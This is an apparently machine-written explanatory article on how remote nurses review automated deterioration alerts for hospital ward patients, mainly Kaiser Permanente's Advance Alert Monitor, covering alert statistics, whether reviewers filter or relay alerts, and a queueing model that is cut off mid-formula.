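# Centralized remote nurse review of automated deterioration alerts

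## Deterioration alerts and the people who receive them

In centralized remote nurse review, nurses at another site respond to computer-generated warnings about hospital patients. Software uses the medical record to estimate how likely each patient on a general ward is to become critically ill. When the estimate is high enough, a nurse reads the patient's chart and then contacts the hospital. The best-known programme of this kind is in Northern California, at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. Remote intensive care centres do related work.

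Suppose a 70-year-old man is on a medical ward with pneumonia and has been stable for two days. At two in the morning, a new blood result raises his computer-calculated risk score above the level at which the hospital wants someone to check on him. He is asleep. His nurse has several other patients, the doctor on call is covering more than one ward, and the hospital's emergency nurses are busy on another floor. The hospital has to decide who should receive the alert.

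### Scores, thresholds and teams

Clinical deterioration means a ward patient's worsening towards unplanned intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six early warning scores across 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. It defined deterioration as a death on the ward or a direct transfer from the ward to intensive care, which occurred in 4.6% of stays. These events are easy to count, but the measure is slightly odd because a transfer is partly the staff's decision. If a doctor acts on an alert early and the patient recovers on the ward, the alert counts as a false alarm.

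Vital signs often change hours before a patient is obviously in trouble, and an early warning score turns these changes into a number that estimates the risk. Manual scores need only a chart and a pen. Hospitals across England use the one in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). The nurse measures breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, and gives each reading points according to how far it is from normal. New confusion adds three points, and needing supplemental oxygen adds two. A patient who goes onto oxygen and becomes confused has five points from those two changes alone.

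Five points is also an alert threshold, the score at which the system issues an alert. In NEWS2, a score of five calls for urgent review by a clinician with skills in acute illness, and a score of seven calls for emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills.

A computer can recalculate an automated score every hour and can include laboratory results, chronic illnesses and the trend of earlier readings. More data does not guarantee a better score. In the Yale comparison, eCART, a machine-learning score with dozens of inputs, did best, but NEWS, the simple predecessor of NEWS2, came second. At comparable settings, a larger share of alerts were true with NEWS than with either of the other two commercial AI products, including the Epic Deterioration Index, the most widely available score of the group.

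A deterioration score is useful only if someone responds to it. The rapid response team (RRT) is a group of hospital staff, usually including a critical care nurse, who go to a ward patient who may be deteriorating. A team led by physicians is usually called a medical emergency team, and some hospitals have a similar service called critical care outreach. An RRT is meant to arrive in time to prevent cardiac arrest, whereas a cardiac arrest team comes after the heart has stopped. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Rapid Response Systems* (2019), a primer from the US federal agency for healthcare quality, any staff member may typically call the team for a heart rate above 140, a sudden change in mental state, or serious concern about the patient.

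According to the same primer, RRTs slightly reduce unexpected cardiac arrests on wards but do not change overall hospital mortality. One plausible reason is that the team often learns of a deteriorating patient too late or not at all. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* attributes most of the remaining failures to monitoring, recognition and the call to the team, which all depend on someone at the bedside raising the alarm. Automated alerts are intended to reduce these failures.

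### How many alerts are false

The fix has a drawback, and its size is measurable from the Yale figures. The table scales these figures to 1,000 patients, counting each hospital stay as one patient, for NEWS with an alert threshold of seven.

| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 31 | 111 | 142 |
| No alert | 15 | 843 | 858 |
| Total | 46 | 954 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of this table.

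- Sensitivity is the share of patients who deteriorate for whom the system issued an alert: 31 of 46, or 67%.
- Specificity is the share of patients who do not deteriorate for whom it issued none: 843 of 954, or 88%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that deterioration follows: 31 of 142, or 22%.
- Number needed to evaluate is the inverse of positive predictive value. Here it is 142 divided by 31, so staff must assess between four and five patients to find one who will deteriorate.

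Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the same hospitals had set it at five, the system would have issued alerts for 318 of every 1,000 patients and identified 39 of the 46. It would have found eight more patients but issued 168 more false alerts.

A specificity of 88% sounds respectable, and the alerts are still mostly false, because there are so many more well patients to be wrong about. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, set out the relation, in which prevalence is the share of patients who will deteriorate:

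PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

They put the prevalence of deterioration at about 2% per patient-day. At that rate, a third of the alerts from even a hypothetical score with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be false. If the specificity were 96%, two thirds would be false. They therefore want hospitals to judge a score by its sensitivity together with its positive predictive value, number needed to evaluate or alert rate, instead of the usual summary statistics, which don't account for prevalence.

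Results on real wards can be much worse than those in the table. Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, applied NEWS2 to some 100,000 admissions at a hospital in Birmingham, England. Using the first score of each day and a threshold of five, they found that clinicians would have to evaluate 52 patients for each one who died or went to intensive care within 24 hours. Nurses there recorded between four and five scores per patient per day, so responding to every score of five or more would mean 37.6 alerts a day per 100 patients. At an assumed hour per response, that would take nearly eight full-time clinicians per 100 beds. Much of the difference between the Yale and Birmingham numbers needed to evaluate comes from what the researchers counted. The Birmingham team counted days, while the Yale team counted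 whole stays. The Birmingham team also excluded patients with a decision against resuscitation, among whom most of the deaths occurred.

People who receive mostly false alerts stop answering them, a problem usually called alert fatigue. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of ward monitoring, 30 of the 48 studies that looked at alerts reported mainly negative effects, and in some hospitals staff avoided the alarms or switched them off. *Assessment of nurses interventions in the Management of Clinical Alarms* repeats a rule of thumb that staff answer an alarm about as often as they believe it, so an alarm they think is 10% reliable gets a response about 10% of the time. By that rule, staff would answer 22% of the alerts in the table. If they could not tell true alerts from false ones, they would reach about seven of the 31 patients whom the score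 had correctly picked out. Nurses know their patients, so they would do better than chance. Most of this evidence also concerns monitors that sound far more often than a risk score crosses its threshold, so it applies only partly to deterioration alerts. Romero-Brufau and colleagues suspect there is a "sweet spot" for how often alerts occur, since staff who hardly ever get one forget what to do with it.

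### Three routes for an alert

The oldest approach relies on the bedside nurse to call for help. Under the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), the ward's registered nurse immediately informs the medical team at a score of five and a more senior doctor at seven. Automated systems can alert the same people. The hospital in *Implementation of an Electronic National Early Warning System to Decrease Clinical Deterioration* recalculated scores hourly, showed them on a dashboard, and added an alarm and text messages. The bedside nurse can look at the patient and knows whether he was like this yesterday, but she also has the least time to spare.

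A nurse who adds up a score on paper can decide not to pass it on. Pankhurst and colleagues describe this censoring by ward staff as well documented, "whether appropriate or not". Software that sends every score above the threshold removes this unofficial human filter.

Other hospitals send the alert straight to the RRT. *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)* (Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues, 2022) describes a hospital in Riyadh where ward nurses used to record vital signs by hand, work out the score and call the team. After the change, a wireless network relayed the readings and scores to the team automatically. At four of the seven Yale campuses, RRT nurses likewise received alerts on mobile devices. Sending alerts this way means the team no longer relies on a call from someone at the bedside who may be busy or hesitant. However, it also sends all 111 false alerts in the table to the hospital's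 scarcest nurses, who know nothing about the patient until they open the chart or walk to the ward.

The remaining route sends the alert first to an off-site nurse, who reads the chart and contacts the hospital. Escobar (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, says Kaiser keeps its scores off hospital staff's screens and sends them to such nurses because of alert fatigue. A reviewer with no patients of her own can read without interruption, and after some months has seen far more alerts than any ward nurse will. She cannot see the patient, though, and her review takes time, which matters more when the alert comes late. Kaiser's alerts are designed to give 12 hours' warning. In the Yale data, with missed cases counted as zero, the median warning at the higher threshold was eight hours for NEWS and one hour for the Epic index. It is hard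 to justify waiting for a chart review when there is only an hour's warning.

### Tele-ICU centres, filtering and relaying

Remote nurses monitored hospital patients before they reviewed ward alerts. A tele-ICU is a remote centre whose nurses and physicians watch or advise on patients in several intensive care units, using live feeds from monitors and ventilators, laboratory results and a video link to the bedside. *An evaluation of the impact of the implementation of the Tele-ICU* describes a programme in which one nurse is responsible for up to 50 patients, and the remote physicians give advice but leave the orders to their colleagues on site. *The effect of telemedicine in critically ill patients*, a systematic review, includes an academic centre where remote staff had a larger role, following electronic alerts and stepping in when bedside clinicians were slow to answer an alarm. Software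 helps remote staff choose where to look. A nurse in *Communication and role clarity inform TeleICU use* skims the patients whom it colours green and reads further into the red ones. An intensive care patient already has continuous monitoring and a nurse with perhaps one other patient, so the remote team provides a second check, whereas on a general ward at night the remote reviewer may be the first person in hours to look closely at the patient.

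Remote reviewers also differ in what they may do with an alert. A filtering reviewer may withhold it, while a relaying reviewer passes every alert on with added information. If a filtering reviewer handles the 142 alerts in the table, the hospital gets fewer calls, as intended, but some of the alerts she withholds may be for the 31 patients who are about to deteriorate. With a relaying reviewer, the hospital still gets 142 calls, but each comes with a reading of the chart that covers what has changed, what the doctors have already done about it, and whether the patient has said he does not want intensive care. If she misjudges the chart, the hospital still gets the alert, though she can delay it by being slow. She cannot cut the number of interruptions, so if she reduces alert fatigue at all, it is by making the calls more worth answering.

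Published accounts of Kaiser's programme leave it unclear whether its nurses filter alerts or pass them all on. In Escobar's description, the nurse reviews the chart and contacts the rapid response team (RRT) nurse, with no mention of a decision in between. In AHRQ PSNet's *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), the nurse uses the review to decide whether contacting the RRT nurse is the right next step. The programme is evidence about filtering only if the second account is accurate.

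It also affects how much credit the reviewers can be given. A hospital that adopts remote review usually gets a new deterioration score at the same time, and often more RRT nurses and a fixed routine for responding. Kaiser's threshold also produced few alerts even before nurses reviewed them, about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. If fewer patients die afterwards, it is unclear whether the remote reviewers contributed or whether the same alerts would have worked as well if sent directly to the hospital.

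A similar choice now arises outside medicine. An AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks for someone else, can stop to report a problem or ask for permission. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who can approve or refuse its actions. A principal who gets too many such requests may start approving them unread. Would escalation, the passing of a case to someone with more authority or skill, improve if a reviewer between the two read the record before anyone disturbed the principal?

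## How Kaiser Permanente's programme handles an alert

One remote team of nurses receives the deterioration alerts from all 21 Kaiser Permanente Northern California hospitals. The programme, the Advance Alert Monitor (AAM), combines an hourly risk score, a remote review of the patient's chart and a standard response at the hospital. Kaiser first tried the score at two hospitals without remote nurses, so there is a record of how the programme worked before Kaiser added them.

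### The score

The AAM score estimates the probability that a ward patient will need an unplanned transfer to intensive care, or die on the ward, within the next 12 hours. Its developers fitted it to 649,418 hospitalizations at Kaiser hospitals between 2010 and 2013. The patient deteriorated in 19,153 of them, or about 3%.

The method is discrete-time logistic regression. "Discrete-time" means that the analysts divide each stay into short periods and treat every period as a separate observation, so the same patient can be at low risk on Monday and at high risk on Tuesday. Logistic regression gives each predictor a weight, adds up the weighted predictors and converts the total into a probability:

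ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of deterioration, each x is a predictor, such as pulse, and each b is a weight. The software recalculates p every hour for every eligible patient. It skips patients already in intensive care and those receiving comfort care only.

Escobar lists laboratory tests, vital signs, neurological status, care directives and length of stay among the predictors, along with two composite scores. The Laboratory-based Acute Physiology Score uses vital signs, neurological checks and 16 laboratory tests to measure how unstable a patient is now. The Comorbidity Point Score uses diagnoses from the past 12 months to measure the burden of long-term illness. A patient with heart failure, diabetes and steady readings has a high comorbidity score and a low physiology score. Escobar, Turk and colleagues (2016) explain in *Piloting electronic medical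 record–based early detection of inpatient deterioration in community hospitals* that the developers left out the admitting diagnosis, which had helped an earlier model, because the software could not extract it reliably in real time. The same equation is therefore used for a patient with pneumonia and one recovering from bowel surgery, and it produces a probability without indicating what is wrong.

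The system issues an alert when a patient's 12-hour risk of deterioration reaches 8%. At that threshold it produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients, with a sensitivity of 49% and a C statistic of 0.82. The C statistic is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Romero-Brufau and colleagues distrust this and other summary measures. In *Development and validation of an electronic medical record-based alert score*, Kipnis, Turk and colleagues (2016) found that the AAM score beat NEWS and eCART, but they were testing their own product. The Yale comparison did not include the AAM score.

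About half of the patients who deteriorate never trigger an alert, so the remote nurses have no reason to open their charts. Those patients still depend on someone at the bedside to notice and call for help.

Roughly nine in ten alerts are also false in the strict sense that the patient will not deteriorate within the next 12 hours. If the probabilities are accurate, an 8% threshold means staff must assess up to 12 or 13 alerts to find one patient who will. *Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (Dummett, Adams and colleagues, 2016) gives a number needed to evaluate of 10 to 12 for the pilot, which used the same threshold, and reports that clinicians had found this workload acceptable. Patients with false alerts are still unwell, though. At hospitals where the programme had not yet started, a fifth of all patients whose scores reached the threshold died within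 30 days.

Dummett and colleagues put the pilot's sensitivity at only 25%. Scoring patients every hour, rather than every six hours as in the pilot, gives the software more chances to catch each one, which may explain some of the later improvement. The researchers may also have counted differently.

### From the alert to the bedside

Suppose the 70-year-old man with pneumonia is in a Kaiser hospital when a new blood result at two in the morning raises his risk from 5% to 9%. The alert goes to a dashboard that the remote nurses watch around the clock, and nothing appears on his ward. One of the nurses opens his chart.

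Published descriptions of this review give little detail. The nurse presumably looks for what has changed. According to Dummett and colleagues, breathing difficulty, abnormal heart rhythms, changes in mental state and worsening infection account for over 80% of deterioration in Kaiser's hospitals. She can also see whether the doctors are already treating the problem, as they often are. The score does not take this into account. In *Alert Driven Rescue*, a dissertation on sepsis patients at Kaiser hospitals, Linnen (2018) found that alerts frequently came within hours of admission, when the first round of sepsis treatment was still under way. Someone who reads the chart can recognise that such an alert reflects a problem already being treated, or notice that the treatment isn't working.

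The remote nurse then contacts the hospital's RRT nurse. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) describes the two nurses reviewing the case together, so the RRT nurse already knows why the score rose when she reaches the bedside. The RRT nurse then carries out a structured assessment and contacts the patient's physician, usually a hospitalist (a doctor who specialises in caring for inpatients).

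The physician has two main options and can use both. One is a clinical rescue protocol, which may include moving the man to intensive care before he collapses. The other is an urgent palliative care consultation. Some patients who reach the threshold are near the end of their lives, and the alert may be the last good opportunity to ask what they want. At the pilot hospitals, the RRT made one phone call to a social worker, who brought in the palliative care staff and made sure the patient had named someone to make decisions for him.

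The hospital has three hours from the alert to respond, so by five o'clock the RRT nurse must have assessed the man, consulted the hospitalist and reviewed the treatment plan. She records this with a "dot phrase", a typed shortcut that inserts standard wording into the electronic record. The remote nurse later checks the chart to see whether the response took place. This check is closer to auditing than to triage, and it would be useful even if her first reading of the chart added nothing.

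Three hours is workable here because the score covers the next 12 hours, though it would be far too long for a cardiac arrest. The pilot hospitals accordingly ranked AAM alerts below both cardiac arrests and ordinary RRT calls. But some of those 12 hours have already passed when the alert appears. Escobar, Turk and colleagues found that nurses usually entered vital signs 15 to 30 minutes after taking them, and occasionally two hours after. Slow servers could add another hour or two. Hourly scoring shortens the wait for the next calculation but doesn't reduce the delay in entering vital signs.

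According to AHRQ PSNet, RRT nurses have consistently complied more than 90% of the time with the programme's requirements, which apply around the clock in 21 hospitals. The figure comes from a 2022 paper by Vanessa Martinez, the director of Kaiser's virtual nursing service, and colleagues. Kaiser measures compliance from the RRT nurses' own documentation, so the figure reflects whether they recorded an assessment in time, not whether the patient's treatment changed. Escobar could not establish exactly what clinicians did after an alert, or when.

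### Staffing and oversight

Kaiser decided that each hospital needed the equivalent of 4.2 full-time RRT nurses. If each works 40 hours a week, that is exactly enough to keep one nurse on duty for all 168 hours of the week, with no allowance for holidays or sickness. At hospitals where the programme is active, these nurses have no regular patients. Between alerts they make rounds of high-risk patients and answer other emergency calls. Kaiser also made palliative care and other support services available seven days a week.

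These posts came with the programme. Dummett and colleagues report that the business case for extending it included a formal budget request for properly staffed RRTs, and Paulson and colleagues list standardised RRT staffing among the programme's results. Nurses free to go to any bedside at any hour could plausibly save lives even without a score.

Paulson and colleagues put the workload at about 16,000 alerts a year. That is 44 a day, or roughly two per hospital, so the remote team receives a new alert about every 33 minutes. AHRQ PSNet does not give the team's size, but a small group could evidently cover the whole region. A single hospital would have to pay for a nurse around the clock to read two alerts a day. Escobar accepts that the arrangement depends on economies of scale and may not be feasible for many hospitals.

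A permanent oversight committee, modelled on those that already supervised critical care and cardiac arrests, runs the programme. Each hospital is expected to have a local lead. The hospitals compare results on shared dashboards and in joint calls, and Kaiser ranks them. Kaiser Permanente's *A model of excellence* (2025) praises the intensive care nurses at its Antioch hospital for coming first six years running and attributes this partly to their following the regional workflow consistently.

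### The pilot without remote nurses

The programme began at Kaiser's South San Francisco hospital in November 2013 and at its Sacramento hospital in April 2014. In a two-week trial before the launch, programmers phoned alerts to selected physicians while staff worked out how to respond to them. Once the system was live, the software calculated new scores every six hours and displayed them on the dashboard where doctors and nurses looked up their patients. A rapid response team nurse who found an alert there took new vital signs, assessed the patient and told the physician, the social worker and the bedside nurse. The hospitalist then reviewed the chart and saw the patient.

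By the end of November 2015, the system had scored 26,386 patients and issued 3,881 alerts for 1,413 of them. Patients who triggered an alert had nearly three on average. South San Francisco averaged two alerts a day and Sacramento averaged four.

The pilot had many early problems. The software once stopped issuing alerts over a weekend, and another time a whole class of patients stopped receiving scores. Soon after the launch, an alert came for a patient who had just left intensive care, and the team discovered that no protocol specified whether the intensive care doctors or the hospitalists were responsible for him. Doctors found the original documentation checklist redundant and annoying, and it went through more than 30 revisions before the staff settled on a short note.

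Two difficulties bear on the later decision to add remote nurses. Staff had to remember to check the dashboard every six hours, because it could not send them a message. The system also could not track responses to alerts, so nobody could easily find out whether anyone had responded. This second problem carried a legal risk, because a score displayed in the record is clinical information, and a doctor or hospital that ignores it may be liable if the patient is harmed.

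When Kaiser extended the programme to its other 19 hospitals, it took the scores off clinicians' dashboards and "interposed" a remote nurse between the software and the RRT, as Paulson and colleagues put it. Escobar gave alert fatigue as the reason, but the pilot papers contain little sign of it, and it would be surprising at two to four alerts a day. Nobody had asked for the system to be switched off, although the researchers never formally surveyed the staff. Hourly scoring might have caused fatigue, because a dashboard that updates 24 times a day is much harder to keep checking than one that updates four times.

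The remote nurses address both of the documented difficulties, because they watch the dashboard continuously and follow up each response. The pilot team (Escobar, Turk and colleagues) had proposed a cheaper remedy that needed no extra nurses, in which the software would send scores to the RRT's smartphones and track who had responded. Kaiser chose remote nurses instead and never published a comparison of the two approaches. Its leaders had also decided to expand because the pilot's results were encouraging, so the score and the hospital response already looked promising before any remote nurse was involved.

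Removing the displays had at least one drawback. Dummett and colleagues describe some clinicians "chasing the alert", or watching for patients whose scores were rising and treating them before they reached the threshold. Some of those patients stabilised and never triggered an alert. Doctors cannot do this without seeing the scores, and Kaiser describes the remote nurse's work as starting only after a score crosses the threshold.

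### Whether the nurse can withhold an alert

Kaiser's accounts differ on whether the remote nurse filters alerts or relays them. The people who built the programme say the nurse relays them. The summary by Paulson and colleagues matches Escobar's account, in which the nurse reviews the chart and then makes a call, without deciding whether to pass the alert on.

Kaiser's publicity mostly describes the remote nurses as filtering alerts. According to *Real-time in-hospital alerts associated with lower patient mortality*, Kaiser Permanente's press release for Escobar's study, the nurses consult the record "to determine if on-site intervention is needed". It also describes the alerts as "curated", to spare bedside staff unnecessary interruptions. In AHRQ PSNet's more explicit account, the remote nurse alerts the RRT nurse if the score and the chart together confirm signs of deterioration.

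Other accounts fall somewhere in between. *Early warning system for hospitalized patients*, a case study from Kaiser Permanente's health policy institute, describes the remote nurse contacting the RRT nurse after an in-depth review, but later on the same page it describes the remote nurses identifying "when they need to alert" her. In Kaiser Permanente's *Behind-the-scenes alert system ‘another set of eyes’* (2022), the remote team determines "what level of on-site intervention is needed". That suggests a third possibility, in which hospital staff hear about every alert but the remote nurse advises on how urgent each one is.

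The better sources support relaying. AHRQ PSNet's account is second-hand and contains at least one clear mistake. It identifies the two pilot hospitals as the intervention group in the mortality study, but the study's main analysis excluded them. The word "curated" is also compatible with relaying, because the call goes to the RRT nurse, which spares the bedside nurse the alarm whether or not anyone has filtered it. Still, a journal's one-sentence summary of a workflow could easily omit the exceptions, and Kaiser has used the language of filtering since 2020. The nurses probably call about nearly every alert and use their discretion in a few obvious cases, such as a patient whose family has just agreed to comfort care, but this is a guess.

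No one has published a count of the alerts that the remote nurses withhold, which would settle the matter. The figure of 16,000 alerts a year appears to be the number that reaches the nurses, before any filtering. Escobar's study covered about 153,000 ward hospitalizations a year, each lasting about three and a half days, which implies roughly 1,500 patients on the wards at any time. One alert a day for every 35 patients would produce between 15,000 and 16,000 a year. There is also no published data on how many calls the nurses make, or on what happened to any patients they decided not to call about.

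Even if the nurses withheld half of the two daily alerts, each RRT would be spared only one call a day. Kaiser protects its staff from alert fatigue mainly by setting the threshold at 8%, which keeps the number of alerts low, and by sending the alerts to a nurse with no patients of her own. The mortality result can't be used to tell whether the nurses filter alerts, because the study counted every patient whose score reached the threshold, whether or not anyone called the hospital.

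Kaiser does not appear to have announced any change to the programme in 2025 or 2026. Its February 2025 article about Antioch describes the alert going to the hospital's RRT nurses and doesn't mention the remote team. The workflow may have changed, but the article is a tribute to the hospital's own nurses, so Kaiser had little reason to mention anyone else. A flyer from a year earlier (Kaiser Permanente, 2024) describes the remote nurse reviewing each alert and contacting the RRT.

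## What a second reviewer can add and lose, in theory

Kaiser has never published how many alerts its remote nurses withhold, but some arithmetic shows what withholding them would do. A score followed by a filtering reviewer amounts to two diagnostic tests in series. The second test takes place only if the first is positive, and the hospital gets a call only if both are. Statisticians call this the AND rule, or "believe the negative", because a single negative result settles the matter. In *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, Böttcher, D’Orsogna and Chou (2025) give the combined accuracy when the two tests err independently:

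Combined sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂

Combined specificity = Sp₁ + (1 − Sp₁) × Sp₂

Here Se₁ and Sp₁ are the sensitivity and specificity of the score, Se₂ is the share of true alerts that the reviewer passes on, and Sp₂ is the share of false alerts that she withholds. Since Se₂ cannot be more than 1, the combined sensitivity cannot exceed that of the score alone. A reviewer who only filters alerts can lose patients the score flagged but cannot find patients it missed. The benefit to the hospital is fewer false calls.

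Suppose a region about the size of Kaiser's has 1,470 ward patients and one alert a day for every 35 of them, or 42 alerts a day. Suppose also that 4 of the 42 are true, and that the reviewer withholds half of the false alerts and 5% of the true ones. These last three figures are hypothetical. The share of true alerts is roughly consistent with the number needed to evaluate in Kaiser's pilot, but nobody has measured the two withholding rates.

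The reviewer then passes on 19 false alerts and 3.8 true ones, so calls to the hospitals fall from 42 a day to about 23. Positive predictive value rises from about 10% to 17%, and the number needed to evaluate falls from 10.5 to 6. But the reviewer also dismisses 0.2 true alerts a day, which is one patient every five days or 73 a year. If the score has a sensitivity of 49%, as Kaiser's does, adding the reviewer lowers it to 47%. Some of those 73 patients would get help anyway, because the software calculates a new score every hour and a bedside nurse may notice the deterioration.

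### When the two tests make the same mistakes

A score and a nurse who look at the same patient will often be wrong together. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an intestinal infection in French sheep, gives the formulas for that case:

Combined sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂ + c₁

Combined specificity = 1 − [(1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) + c₀]

The new terms are covariances, which are positive when the two tests agree more often than expected by chance. A positive covariance among patients who deteriorate (c₁) raises the combined sensitivity, while one among patients who do not (c₀) lowers the combined specificity because the second test repeats the first one's false alarms.

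The second effect can be large. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give results for 1,309 people with symptoms who took the same stool test for hidden blood twice. Of the 1,299 without bowel cancer, 129 had a false positive on the first test and 111 on the second. The second test's overall specificity was therefore 91%, and if the errors had been independent, it would have cleared all but about 11 of the first 129. Instead, 63 were positive again, presumably because many had a harmless source of bleeding that was still there, so the second test removed only about half of the false positives.

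The worked example avoids this problem only because its two rates apply to patients who have already triggered an alert. A hospital that tested its nurses on ordinary charts and multiplied the results would probably overestimate how many false alerts they would remove, and might also overestimate how many true alerts they would lose. As *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains, when two tests tend to agree, the second is more sensitive among people who were positive on the first.

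### Moving the threshold

*Time for a diagnostic sea-change* repeats the usual advice for tests in series, which is to start with a highly sensitive test and follow it with a specific one. The second test can be more expensive because fewer people need it. Kaiser's arrangement starts with the specific test instead. In the example, the score has a specificity of 97%, but half of the patients who deteriorate never reach the nurse. A lower threshold would send her more of these patients, and she could then hold back some of the extra false alerts.

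The number of extra alerts this would produce depends on the score. In Birmingham, Pankhurst and colleagues found that raising the sensitivity of NEWS2 by ten percentage points doubled the number of alerts. The table applies this relation to the example, with the same hypothetical reviewer. Kaiser's score might produce more or fewer extra alerts for the same gain in sensitivity.

| Arrangement | Charts reviewed per day | Calls per day | True cases among the calls | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
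|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present threshold, no filtering | 0 | 42 | 4.0 | 10% | 49% |
| Higher threshold, no filtering | 0 | 23 | 3.3 | 14% | 40% |
| Present threshold, filtering | 42 | 23 | 3.8 | 17% | 47% |
| Lower threshold, filtering | 84 | 44 | 4.6 | 10% | 56% |

A hospital can reduce calls at no cost by raising the threshold, so the third row should be compared with the second. For the same number of calls, using a reviewer catches about one more true case every two days. The fourth row shows how filtering can recover sensitivity. The hospitals get about as many calls as they would with no reviewer and the present threshold, but the calls include 4.6 true cases a day instead of 4.

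That gain depends on the reviewer withholding few true alerts. If she withheld more than about 17% of them at the lower threshold, the hospitals would find no more patients than before. She might well withhold more than 5%, because the patients added by a lower threshold have the least alarming-looking readings.

A better score would also cut false alerts. The systematic review *Statistical Modeling and Aggregate-Weighted Scoring Systems in Prediction of Mortality* (2019) found that scores fitted by regression or machine learning produced 4.9 alerts for each true case, compared with 7.1 for scores that add up points. Kaiser has already made that improvement.

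### What a chart contains that the score does not

All of this assumes that the reviewer can tell true alerts from false ones. If she looked only at the numbers used to calculate the score, she might catch a typing error or a combination of readings that the equation handles badly. Otherwise she could add little, because a well-fitted model already uses most of the information in those numbers. She would be withholding alerts almost at random, and would lose about as large a share of the true alerts as of the false ones.

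Experts who have information the score lacks can help even when they are less accurate than the score. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors admitted 86% of them, and with hindsight 55% of the doctors' decisions were right. A simple rule based on a nine-item risk score was right 60% of the time and almost as sensitive. The researchers matched 1,000 pairs of patients, identical on all nine items, and calculated what would have happened if the doctors' decisions had been swapped within each pair. The swap would have increased the number of errors in 42 pairs, reduced it in two, and made no difference in the rest. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine items, increases and reductions should have been about equally common.

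For example, a doctor could find out whether the patient took blood thinners, which the score leaves out. But those doctors could also talk to their patients. A remote nurse has only what someone has written down, so she may have less to add. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) argues that human judgement is valuable for distinguishing cases that "look the same" to an algorithm. For a deterioration alert, the obvious place to find differences is the free-text notes. The notes may show that a fast pulse is normal for this patient, or that he became confused an hour ago and nobody has entered it in the structured record. Kaiser's score also leaves out the admitting diagnosis, which the nurse can read at a glance.

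Care directives are less simple because the score already uses them as a predictor. The nurse may therefore learn little new about the patient's risk from a decision against resuscitation, but the decision can change what the hospital should do. At the Birmingham hospital, 943 of the 1,076 patients who died outside intensive care had such a decision. Even if an alert for one of them was accurate, rushing the patient to intensive care could be the wrong response. Treatment already begun can also change the right response, since a call adds little if the doctor changed the antibiotic half an hour ago and is still on the ward.

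In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) generalize this into the rule that extra knowledge has value only if it changes the action. They define the "boundary regret" of a piece of information as the best expected payoff once it is known, minus the expected payoff of keeping the original action. The value of consulting the reviewer is the average boundary regret over everything she might find.

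An 8% threshold for calling makes sense if missing a patient is 11.5 times as bad as making a needless call. If a note lowers the nurse's estimate for one patient from 30% to 15%, she has learned a good deal but should still call, so she has added nothing as a filter. If another note lowers her estimate for a patient from 9% to 3%, calling does as much expected harm as 0.97 needless calls, while staying silent does as much as 0.03 × 11.5, or about 0.35. Reading that note avoids harm equal to about 0.6 of a needless call. Most of the value of filtering therefore comes from alerts just above the threshold.

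The same researchers paired an image classifier with five radiologists who had read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions. For each radiologist and condition, they checked whether the radiologist's opinion added the most decision value on the same X-rays where it added the most information. It tended to when missed diseases and false alarms were weighted equally, with a mean correlation of 0.48. When a missed disease was weighted five times as heavily as a false alarm, which is closer to the situation on a ward, the correlation was about zero, even though the radiologists knew just as much. A nurse who relays alerts has an advantage over the radiologists in this study, because her information can affect how fast the RRT nurse goes, what the RRT nurse brings, or whether the RRT nurse phones the palliative care team.

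Useful information can mislead the remote nurse if she counts it twice. She sees an alert, opens the chart, finds a fast pulse and low blood pressure, and feels that the chart confirms the alert, but those readings may be why the score was high. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mistake in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, when the person and the AI share a moderate amount of evidence, someone who ignores the overlap can do worse with a weak AI than with no AI. Radiologists seem to ignore it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists treated the predictions as independent of what they could see themselves. The RRT nurse could make the same mistake if she hears that the score and the remote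 nurse "agree".

### Waiting times and the cost of a night shift

Review also takes time. *Impact of Emergent Physician Notifications from Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry*, a trial of remote heart monitoring, split the delay into three parts: from the event to the monitoring centre, from the centre to the doctor, and from the doctor to the patient. A remote reviewer lengthens the second part by an amount that depends on how many other alerts are waiting.

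Suppose that each review, including the call, takes 15 minutes on average. That is a guess. In *Implantable cardiac monitors*, staff took an average of 34 seconds to check a single heart tracing, but the rate varied from 27 an hour at one hospital to 150 at another, and a whole chart takes longer. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely, the standard formula for a queue with one nurse is:

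Mean wait = ρ ÷ (μ − λ)

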